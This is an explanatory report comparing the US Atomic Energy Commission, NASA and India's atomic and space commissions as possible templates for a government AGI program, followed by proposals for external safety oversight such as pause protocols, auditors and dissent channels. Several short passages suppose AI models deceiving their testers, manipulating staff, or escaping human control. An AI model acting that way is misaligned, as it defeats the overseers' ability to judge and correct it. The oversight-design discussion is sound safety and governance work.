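# What Atomic and Space Commissions Teach About Designing a State AGI Program

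## How the atomic and space commissions were set up

Governments usually run a technology through a ministry. A minister answers for it in parliament, civil servants on ordinary pay scales manage it, and the treasury monitors the spending. After 1945, the United States, France, India and several other countries moved atomic energy from their ordinary ministries to special bodies, and some of them did much the same for space when rockets began to reach orbit. The purest form of these bodies is the autonomous commission, a government body outside the ordinary ministries that has its own legal powers, budget and hiring rules, and has mostly technical people in charge.

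Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, has renewed interest in these bodies. A state that decided to build AGI itself would need an organization to do it, and the atomic and space agencies are the obvious precedents. Some people would copy the autonomous commission. Others would accept a state program only if someone outside it oversaw safety, and still others think no government should run a single program. Much of the disagreement is about safety accountability, which exists when someone independent of the builders learns of hazards, can demand an answer, and can force the builders to change course or stop.

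Most of the useful experience comes from three designs: the United States Atomic Energy Commission (US AEC), which operated from 1947 to 1975; the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA); and India's two commissions, one for atomic energy and one for space.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US Army built the first atomic bombs through the wartime Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves. When the war ended, the project had reactors, enrichment plants, laboratories and a small stock of weapons, and nobody had decided who should own them. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have created a part-time commission open to serving officers. Scientists from the project organized against the bill, President Harry Truman became less supportive of it, and Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that put full-time civilians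 in charge. Truman signed a much-amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. At midnight on 31 December, the US AEC took over all the Army's atomic assets.

Five commissioners headed the Atomic Energy Commission. The president nominated them, the Senate confirmed them, and after a transitional period they served staggered five-year terms, so that no president could easily replace all five at once. They could not hold any other job. They also had removal protection, meaning the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president chose the chairman from among the five, but the chairman had one vote, like the others. A general manager handled day-to-day administration.

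Of the first five US AEC commissioners, only Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was a scientist. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Technical expertise came mainly from the commission's staff and contractors. Congress let the commission hire and pay people outside the civil-service rules when it judged this necessary, but the great majority of those who worked on atomic energy were never federal employees. The government owned the sites and set the tasks, while companies and universities supplied the staff. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos under contract, General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge.

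The most radical part of the Act was its rules on ownership. Congress made the US AEC the sole owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Private owners lost title to any they held, but were compensated. Only the US AEC could own facilities for producing such material, apart from research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium ore, but needed a licence to transfer it once it had left the ground. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. As a result, the United States had almost no private nuclear industry for the first eight years, and companies took part as contractors.

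The US AEC, a civilian agency, also made the weapons. Each year the president had to approve how much fissionable material and how many bombs it would produce, and the armed forces received weapons only when the president ordered a transfer. In the early years, civilians kept custody of the stockpile.

Congress dealt with safety briefly. It authorized the US AEC to issue rules on the possession and use of nuclear materials to protect health and reduce the danger of explosions and other accidents. Since the US AEC owned almost every site, it mostly wrote rules for itself and its contractors. The Act did not create a separate safety body.

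### Restricted Data

The bill's section on secrecy grew stricter as the bill moved through Congress. McMahon's early draft encouraged the spread of scientific information. After news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had reached into the wartime atomic project, the final section was titled "Control of Information".

Its main device was a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Data were exempt only if the US AEC had decided that it could publish them without harming national security.

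Under the ordinary system, a document becomes classified only when an authorized official judges that its release would damage national security and stamps it. The rules for this come mostly from executive orders, which a president can rewrite. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, because Congress fixed its status by subject in a statute, and it stays secret until an official acts to release it. Lawyers and historians later called such information "born secret". Read literally, the definition covers even a calculation that a private physicist makes at home with no government money or documents, though the courts have never fully tested how far the Constitution allows that.

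Two consequences of the definition matter for safety. Because it covered power production as well as bombs, much of what engineers knew about how reactors operate and malfunction was secret from the start. The body that decided what information could be released also owned the reactors.

Access to Restricted Data required a background investigation into a person's character, associations and loyalty. The Federal Bureau of Investigation at first carried out these investigations. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it.

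### The three committees around the US AEC

Congress surrounded the commissioners with three committees, each with a different claim on them.

The General Advisory Committee gave the commissioners outside scientific advice. The president appointed its nine civilian members to six-year terms, and it had to meet at least four times a year to advise on materials, production and research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was its first chairman, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi were also members. The members had great prestige and access to secrets, but the commissioners made the decisions and were free to reject their advice.

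The armed forces were represented by the Military Liaison Committee, whose members were chosen by the War and Navy Departments. Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured this compromise after supporters of civilian control objected to an earlier version that gave officers a say over nearly everything. The US AEC had to consult the committee on any matter the committee judged relevant to military uses, and keep it fully informed about those matters. The committee could not veto a decision, but if it thought the US AEC was acting against the interests of the services, or failing to act, it could take the matter to the secretary of War or the Navy. If the secretary agreed, the dispute went to the president, whose decision was final.

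The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint Committee from here on) was the most unusual of the three. It had nine senators and nine members of the House, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. Joint committees of Congress ordinarily study and report, but this one also handled legislation, and every bill mainly concerned with atomic energy went to it. It could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to appear. The US AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of its activities, even when the committee had not asked. The word "currently" was meant to stop the US AEC from reporting its decisions only after the fact. The Joint Committee lasted until 1977, two years longer than the US AEC.

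The public had no comparable claim. The US AEC had to send Congress regular written reports, and Congress appropriated its budget each year, as it did for any other agency, but it was mainly those eighteen legislators who could examine the details behind the figures.

### What the 1954 Act added

By the early 1950s the monopoly looked out of date. Britain and the Soviet Union had tested bombs, electrical companies wanted to try building reactors, and in December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic energy should be used for peaceful purposes. Congress rewrote the law in August 1954. The new law kept the five commissioners, their protection from removal, Restricted Data and the Joint Committee.

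The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build, own and run reactors under licence, but the fuel stayed government property until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. To help companies learn enough to design reactors, the US AEC could give them access to Restricted Data under permits and declassify more of its information. The Act also eased the patent rules and allowed more sharing with allied governments.

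A company that wanted to run a reactor first applied for a permit to build it, describing the site and design, and later applied for a licence to operate it. Before granting the licence, the US AEC had to find that the reactor would operate with adequate protection for public health and safety. Congress left the meaning of "adequate" almost entirely to the commissioners. Anyone whose interests a licence might affect could ask for a hearing, which gave outsiders their first formal opportunity to contest a decision about atomic energy.

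From 1954, one body, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), designed and produced nuclear weapons, ran research laboratories, encouraged companies to build power reactors, and judged whether those reactors were safe. The last two duties created a promoter-regulator conflict, the conflict of interest that arises when a body must both advance a technology and judge its safety. Congress ended this conflict in 1974 by voting to break up the AEC and place licensing in a separate agency.

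### NASA under the Space Act of 1958

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States already had a model for its response in the US AEC. Senator Clinton Anderson, a member of the Joint Committee, proposed giving the AEC space work as well. Eisenhower preferred to build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research organization founded in 1915 that had about 8,000 employees and was known for its good wind tunnels. The National Aeronautics and Space Act became law on 29 July 1958, and the advisory committee's laboratories began operating as NASA on 1 October.

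Congress put a single administrator in charge of NASA instead of a commission. The administrator, a civilian whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, exercises all of NASA's powers "under the supervision and direction of the President". The post has no fixed term or removal protection, so the president can dismiss an administrator at any time. The first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, had earlier served as a commissioner of the US AEC. The original Act let NASA fill up to 260 scientific, engineering and administrative posts outside the civil-service rules. As with the atomic program, contractors would do most of the building.

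The Space Act treats information in nearly the opposite way from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress told NASA to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination of information" about its work and results. Information NASA acquires is open to public inspection unless another statute protects it or it is classified for national security reasons. Congress added that nothing in the Act allowed the administrator to withhold information from its authorized committees. Those were ordinary standing committees, one in each house, and NASA had no counterpart to the Joint Committee.

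This was possible because other agencies handled the secret part of the space effort. The Act reserved to the Defense Department all activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or the defense of the country, and left the president to decide doubtful cases. Spy satellites went to the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency, and from 1961 to the National Reconnaissance Office, whose existence the government did not admit until 1992. The separation was never perfect. NASA worked with the US AEC on nuclear rocket engines, where Restricted Data applied, and the space shuttle carried classified military payloads in the 1980s and early 1990s. Still, most of what NASA did, including its failures, happened in public view.

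NASA was and remains the judge of safety for its own flights. No outside agency licenses the launches it conducts itself, such as those of the space shuttle or the Artemis moon rocket, though the Federal Aviation Administration has licensed the SpaceX launches that carry crews for NASA since November 2020. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of the Apollo spacecraft in January 1967, Congress created an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviews NASA's work and reports on it but cannot stop it.

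### India's commissions

India began with far less, having no reactor and only a small community of nuclear physicists at independence in 1947. But one of them, Homi Bhabha, had trained at Cambridge and had influence with the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. In April 1948 India passed an Atomic Energy Act that was closer to the British law of 1946 than to the American one. It gave the government control over atomic minerals and power to keep atomic information secret. That August the government set up India's Atomic Energy Commission, with three members, all scientists, and Bhabha as chairman. The commission sat within the Department of Scientific Research and at first had little administrative structure of its own.

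A presidential order of 3 August 1954 created a Department of Atomic Energy directly under the prime minister. Bhabha became its secretary, the official who runs an Indian department and advises its minister, a post that normally went to a career administrator. The physicist who advised on atomic policy now also ran the department that would carry it out, and he had no minister above him except Nehru. He also directed the main research establishment at Trombay, near Bombay. The department kept its headquarters in Bombay, some 1,100 kilometres from the ministries in Delhi.

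The Indian government formalized this personal arrangement in a resolution of 1 March 1958. It reconstituted the Atomic Energy Commission with "full executive and financial powers", on the grounds that atomic energy needed an organization "free from all non-essential restrictions or needlessly inelastic rules". The stated model was the Railway Board, which ran India's railways with much of the authority of a ministry.

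Its mechanics reward a close look:

- The secretary of the Department of Atomic Energy is automatically the chairman of the commission. It has between three and seven members, some of whom may be part-time.
- The commission draws up atomic policy for the prime minister's approval and prepares the department's budget. Once Parliament has voted the money, the commission can spend it with the administrative and financial powers of the Government of India itself, where other departments would have to go back to the finance ministry for permission.
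- The chairman can overrule the other members. One of them has a partial defence: the member for finance may insist that a disagreement about money go to the prime minister and the finance minister.
- Policy recommendations reach the prime minister through the chairman.

US commissioners could be outvoted but not ignored, while members of India's commission can be both, except on financial matters. The US AEC's structure was set by a statute, which only Congress could change. India's rests on a 1958 executive resolution, which a government could in principle alter without asking Parliament. In practice, the prime minister has kept the atomic portfolio ever since, and the chairmen have been scientists and engineers.

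Space research began within this system. Bhabha's department sponsored a national committee for space research in 1962 under the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, who later succeeded Bhabha as head of atomic energy while still leading the space effort. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), founded in 1969, at first belonged to the atomic department. After Sarabhai's death the government separated the two, creating a Space Commission and a Department of Space in June 1972. As with atomic energy, the new arrangement was under the prime minister, with executive and financial powers and a technical chairman who also serves as secretary of the department. The chairman heads ISRO as well. The government had evidently come to see the atomic model as a template for any strategic technology.

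The space program inherited only some of the atomic program's secrecy. It has had only the general Official Secrets Act, while atomic information fell under special provisions that a new Atomic Energy Act tightened in 1962. Safety regulation came late in the atomic program. The government created an Atomic Energy Regulatory Board by executive order in 1983 and had it report to India's Atomic Energy Commission. Parliament gave the board a statutory basis only in December 2025, in a law that also opened nuclear power to private companies.

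### The designs compared

| | US AEC (1947–1975) | NASA (since 1958) | India's atomic and space commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads it | Five commissioners with one vote each; the president picks the chairman | One civilian administrator under the president | A chairman who is also secretary of the department, under the prime minister |
| Who can dismiss the head | The president, but only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance; the president may move the chairmanship to another commissioner | The president, at any time and for any reason | The government, in practice the prime minister; the founding resolutions give no removal protection |
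| Who sees secrets | Cleared staff, contractors and advisers; the Military Liaison Committee on military matters; the Joint Committee | Few secrets to see; congressional committees keep their right to information | The department and the prime minister; Parliament has no counterpart of the Joint Committee |
| Who regulates safety | The US AEC itself, including private reactors from 1954 | NASA itself for the launches it conducts, with an advisory panel since the Apollo fire; the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches of NASA crews | Atomic: the department, then from 1983 a board reporting to the commission. Space: ISRO itself |
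| Who controls money | Congress, through yearly appropriations; the Joint Committee also came to authorize spending in advance | Congress, through yearly authorizations and appropriations | Parliament votes the total; the commission spends it with the government's own powers |

Only the Indian bodies closely fit the definition of an autonomous commission. The US AEC was legally independent but had few technical people at the very top, and NASA is better described as an executive agency whose founding law gave it broad powers.

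### State AGI programs and the position in December 2026

A state AGI program is an AGI development project that a government owns, directs or controls, regardless of who employs the staff. At Hanford, for example, General Electric paid the workers, but the program was clearly the government's. A government that only buys access to a company's model or regulates the company does not have a state AGI program in this sense.

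The United States has no declared state AGI program, but Congress has received a prominent proposal for one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* quotes it at length. According to MeriTalk, the commission also wanted multiyear contracting authority and the Pentagon's top "DX" priority rating for AI development.

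The government does run the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department, which inherited the US AEC's laboratories, leads it. The White House compared its scale to the Manhattan Project, but its stated aim is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The work includes AI models for science, supercomputers, shared data and automated laboratories. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year, and $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools from outside partners. Public funding is less certain. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress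 rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft offers about $467.8 million for Genesis work. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December.

The names of the newer initiatives can mislead. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that for now the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. A separate White House accord on safe development fills one page and sets no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon declined.

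The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. It coordinates federal policy and builds no models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. It had no statutory authority or budget when Trump announced it. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the vice chairs is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, described by Bonk (2026) in *DOJ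 just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, is a separate unit that dates from November and focuses on misuse of the technology by "bad actors".

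## The case for an autonomous AGI commission

The case for an autonomous AGI commission starts with the claim that AGI would be too dangerous, or too decisive in war, for a company to own. A government that took it over could not run it through an ordinary ministry, because ministries hire slowly, pay poorly and buy equipment through central offices that know nothing about it. The work should therefore go to a civilian body with its own budget and hiring rules that reports directly to the head of government. Supporters can also argue that a commission would be freer to pause for safety reasons, because it has no investors to satisfy and no domestic competitor to beat. If its scientists saw a hazard, they could take it straight to someone with the power to halt the work.

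Hardly anyone makes the full case for an autonomous AGI commission. American writers have mostly argued for taking AGI out of private hands, and Indian scientists and politicians worked out the reasons for autonomy decades ago, for nuclear reactors. None of the proposals described below explicitly includes such a commission.

### Taking AGI away from companies

The best-known American version is "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after OpenAI fired him. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required outright nationalization, since the labs might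 deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He called his main claim descriptive, but he also argued that the project was the only sane option.

Much of his case concerns who would control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Whoever controls it might be able to overthrow a government, and he did not want a company's chief executive to have that power. The armed forces could already seize power, but laws, courts and long habit restrain them. The AI labs' own governance arrangements, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also thought that without help from the intelligence services, no company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them.

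His safety argument is that a single project could slow down without needing rival labs to agree. Suppose one of several competing labs sees ambiguous warning signs and wants to delay its next training run by three months. If the others carry on, it loses the lead and the delay protects nobody.

Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow for a crisis in which the facts change every week. He compared the task to fighting a war and relied on a serious chain of command to make the hard choices, though he admitted he was not confident that a government project would be competent. His reliance on that chain of command is the weak point of his case. He did not trust lab executives to weigh safety against their lead because they were racing each other. But a president or general racing China would face the same temptation and, under his plan, would also judge whether the next training run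 was safe.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying how such a project might work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that data centers depend on Chinese-made components that could carry hidden means of spying or sabotage. A former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and people worried about security were probably the most likely to talk. Still, if the researcher was right, this is a real argument for a state program, because officials cannot demand an answer about a hazard they have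 never heard of, and a program would at least have some of them working where the AI is developed.

Harris and Harris want a new data center with security designed in from the start, and intelligence operations to disrupt rival projects. They want the project to assess how well its AI control methods work before choosing which capabilities to develop, though they would balance this against the need for speed. They acknowledge that superintelligence may prove impossible to control, and think this possibility should weigh heavily in national strategy. They propose oversight mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command", so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked.

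That analogy covers only part of the problem. A nuclear chain of command settles who may order the use of a weapon, but somebody else has to answer the engineering question of whether a warhead might explode by accident. An AGI program would need answers to both questions, and safety accountability depends on the second.

### Why a ministry will not do

The practical objection to giving an AGI program to an existing department is that it would struggle to hire staff. Most US civil-service salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while AI companies have offered individual researchers packages worth many millions. The United States faced a milder version of this problem in the 1940s and avoided it by having contractors employ the atomic workforce. India had few such contractors, so Homi Bhabha set out to change the civil-service rules instead.

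On 26 April 1948 Bhabha sent Nehru a note on how to organize atomic research. Eurasia Review's *Homi Bhabha*, written by a veteran of the atomic establishment, quotes from it. Bhabha wanted a "very small and high powered body", with perhaps three members and the authority to act, that would report to the prime minister "without any intervening link". India already had a Board of Research on Atomic Energy, but it had 28 members, including officials and industrialists, and could only advise. Bhabha also thought it could not handle secret matters.

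He then negotiated three exemptions with the senior civil service. His department could appoint staff without the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits for the central government. It could also put up buildings without the Central Public Works Department and buy equipment without the Director General of Supplies and Disposals. These exemptions are the most persuasive part of the Indian case, because waiting for a central office to approve a specialized instrument can delay technical work. Each one also removed outsiders who would have seen some of what the department was doing, though supporters can fairly reply that those offices had no expertise in radiation.

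Nehru made the political case in the debates of the Lok Sabha (1958), the lower house of India's parliament. He argued that money was "of the least importance compared to trained men", and that India had so few of these that it had to concentrate them in one establishment rather than scatter them among the universities. The number of graduate scientists and engineers at the establishment had grown from 320 to more than 600 in a year, and its new training school had chosen about 200 of over 7,000 applicants.

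A few weeks earlier, in a statement to the Lok Sabha (1958), he had explained how the commission's leadership would work under its new constitution. Bhabha was already chairman, secretary of the department and director of two research institutes. The member for finance and administration would now work under Bhabha and take over most of his paperwork, leaving him free for policy and science.

Meghnad Saha, an astrophysicist and member of parliament, disagreed. He opened a debate in the Lok Sabha (1954) by calling for the government to scrap the existing commission. He wanted a broader organization with much more money and no secrecy, and he pointed out that the commission had promised in 1948 to build a reactor within five years and had not done so. A deputy minister replied in a personal capacity, because the prime minister alone controlled the subject. Nehru answered in the Lok Sabha (1954)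 that Saha had done "less than justice" to the commission's work.

Three months later the government gave Bhabha his own department, and India's first reactor, Apsara, started up on 4 August 1956. Supporters of autonomy can point out that progress was slow while the commission had little administrative machinery, and that the reactor came two years after the department was created. But Britain supplied the enriched fuel, and a shortage of materials was one of the obstacles Saha had described.

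India's atomic energy program was designed to be secret from the start. When the first atomic energy bill came before the Constituent Assembly in 1948, a member asked why India needed secrecy even for peaceful research, since Britain limited it to defense. Nehru replied, "I do not know how to distinguish between the two", as the scholars Abraham and Ramana recount. An AGI commission could make a similar argument for secrecy about a model that can help design both medicines and weapons.

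Bhabha took safety seriously but kept responsibility for it within his own organization. An early survey had found several laboratories at one of his institutes contaminated above the permitted levels. In February 1960, two years before India's atomic law had safety provisions, he ordered his staff to handle radioactive material in a way that would set a standard for the rest of the country. Health physics teams could question anyone about the materials and procedures in use. This is good evidence for the autonomy view, since it shows that a determined chief can impose a safety rule in a day, without waiting for parliament. But the health physicists worked for Bhabha, and the division heads they questioned were themselves responsible for enforcing the rules.

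Bhabha answered only to Nehru, who told parliament in 1958 that he was a layman on the science and had to rely on his scientific advisers. The only person with authority over the commission therefore depended on it to tell him when something was wrong. Scientists with a direct line to the head of government can report a hazard quickly if they are willing to.

### Later Indian proposals

As recently as January 2019, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, proposed a commission for core information and communication technologies (ICT), modelled on the space and atomic commissions. According to Indian Mandarins' *Niti calls for core ICT commission* (2019), the body would have full executive and financial powers and a budget of 1 billion rupees a year, then about $14 million. It would aim to raise India's share of the world market from about 0.2% to 5% in ten years. In justifying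 the commission, the government reused the 1958 phrase about freedom from "needlessly inelastic rules".

Bhabha had wanted three members, but the ICT commission would have had 15 part-time members, including the national security advisor, the cabinet secretary and the finance secretary. The chairman would have been either NITI Aayog's chief executive or the telecom secretary, so perhaps not an engineer. A secretariat of up to 50 would have done the daily work, and the commission could have employed people of any nationality for up to ten years. That hiring rule might be the most useful feature for an AGI program, and the hardest to reconcile with security vetting. The plan as reported gives nobody responsibility for safety, which is understandable because its aim was to sell more telecom equipment. The plan seems never to have been carried out.

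AI is the direct subject of a report that Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) wrote for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank. The convenor of NatStrat, a Delhi research center, contributed the foreword. They credit the success of India's space and atomic programs to autonomy and steady funding, which let scientists take calculated risks "without short-term political interference". From this they derive several recommendations:

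- a National AI Council under the prime minister, with members from ISRO, the defense research organization, the ministries and private companies;
- a national mission on AI for scientific discovery, modelled on ISRO;
- an "independent, inter-ministerial AI authority" to coordinate funding and protect projects when administrations change;
- a unit within the National Security Council to monitor extreme threats from AI.

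They do not recommend building AGI. They want India to support international "red lines" against systems that escape human control, and to require a national security impact report for every model, Indian or imported. They also want parliament to debate AI policy before the ministries write it, which is nearly the opposite of what Nehru and Bhabha did.

Waslekar and colleagues, whose report praises the commissions most warmly, would put threat monitoring outside the scientific mission. The separation is weaker than it looks, since the prime minister chairs the National Security Council and would chair the AI council too. The report also holds that the atomic program "instilled a culture of safety" and that the world respects both programs for it. It gives no accident rates, radiation doses or inspection findings to support this, and an argument for copying the model needs that evidence.

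### Apollo and public shares

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, accept the idea of a national program but prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model, because civilians ran Apollo in public and its technology spread through the economy. Chessen and Martell estimate that each project cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product a year, or $100 billion today. They argue that a secret military program would concentrate power and frighten people, and they use nuclear power to show the effect of lost trust. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet fear dramatically slowed its adoption.

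The proposed program has seven aims: to spread AI through society, build useful civilian applications, fund neglected technical approaches, pay for safety and security research, assemble national data, expand energy supply, and conduct diplomacy that avoids a militarized race with China. It would be the most open of these designs, which helps accountability because outsiders can see failures. But the proposal includes no body to judge whether a system is safe. The program would pay for rigorous testing, and presumably the people running it would decide what to do about a bad result. Apollo also fits the commission model poorly, since the president could dismiss NASA's administrator at will. Apollo's success suggests that a large technical program needs little legal independence if it has money and the president's backing.

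The 2026 arguments for public ownership start from fairness. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making the public "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, noted that Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, had taken a similar position days earlier. Anger among Trump's supporters about lost jobs and the power held by a few unelected technologists had helped push Trump toward this position.

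Owning shares in AI companies would not be enough to create a state AGI program. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed not to take a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public some of the profits but no knowledge of hazards. A controlling stake could let the government learn about hazards and stop the work, but the treasury would lose money each time the government stopped it.

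### The achievements behind the argument

Supporters of the commission model can cite ISRO's successes. It put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in September 2014, on its first attempt and for about $74 million. In February 2017 it launched 104 satellites on one rocket, and in August 2023 it made India the fourth country to land softly on the Moon. The Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, which launched the first two of these missions, flew 64 times between 1993 and January 2026, though the last two flights failed.

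The atomic record is more mixed. India has 24 reactors with a total capacity of 8,180 megawatts, according to SuperKalam, an Indian exam-preparation site. It built most of them itself, under decades of international restrictions on nuclear trade. But the atomic establishment had forecast 43,500 megawatts by 2000, and capacity that year was only about 2,700. Autonomy protected the program from interference and, it seems, from the consequences of missing its targets.

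Apollo landed twelve people on the Moon in six missions between 1969 and 1972 and cost about $25 billion, unadjusted for inflation. It also offers the best safety evidence in the case for a state program. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for 21 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, although President Kennedy's deadline was less than three years away. No astronaut died on the eleven crewed flights that followed. A government program under severe time pressure did stop to fix the problem, but only after deaths that nobody could have hidden.

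These achievements are good evidence that special bodies can recruit able people and finish difficult projects, but much weaker evidence about safety, even where the safety record was good. NASA's missions could succeed only if its astronauts survived, so the program's goal gave it a reason to protect them. No similar incentive protects a villager living near a uranium mine, or someone harmed by a model that passed its developer's tests. A commission whose targets measure only output, such as megawatts or Moon landings, could meet all of them while the risk to those people grew.

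## The case for a state program with safety oversight outside it

Some people accept that a government might have to build AGI but would not let the builders judge whether it is safe. People who dislike the idea of a state program can also hold this view, since a government might start one anyway, and somebody would then have to check it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on interviews with AI safety and governance experts to work out how to make a single government project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether such a project would be wise.

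The legal means may already exist. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defense contracts and can direct where scarce materials go. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government could use these powers to claim the computing power needed for the largest training runs without formally nationalizing any company, though Congress or the courts might have to agree. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up AI testing in the Energy Department and ask for options for government control, including nationalization.

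### Priorities for the project

Hastings-Woodhouse says she will give four priorities for the project but gives only three. First, the project should keep measuring how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than its makers. If models keep deceiving their testers as they get larger, the problem is probably hard, while a remedy that keeps working on larger models is a good sign. Second, leaders should remain able to abandon the race if the evidence is unfavorable. Third, they should plan from the start how they would use a lead over other countries. She wants a plan that is non-violent and preserves adversaries' sovereignty. If no such plan is possible, she wants the project to turn to diplomacy.

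An organization created to win a race will struggle to stay willing to stop. The seven proposed safety features are information escalation, pause protocols, a board, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a verification project, and a plan for automated research. Most of them are meant to help the organization stay willing to stop.

### How the safety features would work

The engineers who work with a model will usually see a danger first, so information escalation begins with them. They would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI ran its own safety tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

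Urgent warnings would travel through a version of CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for engineers who think a superior is making a dangerous mistake. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited reactor licensing from the US AEC. At the NRC, a panel of three reviews the dispute, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AGI project, a stand-in could argue the case so that the engineer stayed anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse would also widen whistleblower law, which now protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger". That is hard to prove when experts disagree about the danger.

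Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one duty officer. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the project's auditors and risk monitors. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would take over within several more hours. A saboteur could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for longer pauses. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

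The project would also stop at planned checkpoints before a model's main training, before the later training that refines it, before staff used it internally, and before it gained access to new systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses "are likely to be necessary".

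Two teams inside the project would watch the rest of it. Auditors, possibly under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. Risk monitors would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint. This would be their only job, because rivalry with another country could easily bias the estimates of people who also had to decide whether to proceed.

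The geopolitics division would track the progress of rivals, mainly China, and plan for crises such as the theft of a model, a threat of war, or a coup by people inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse separates it from the builders because they might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed poor estimates of German and Soviet progress for the risks they had taken.

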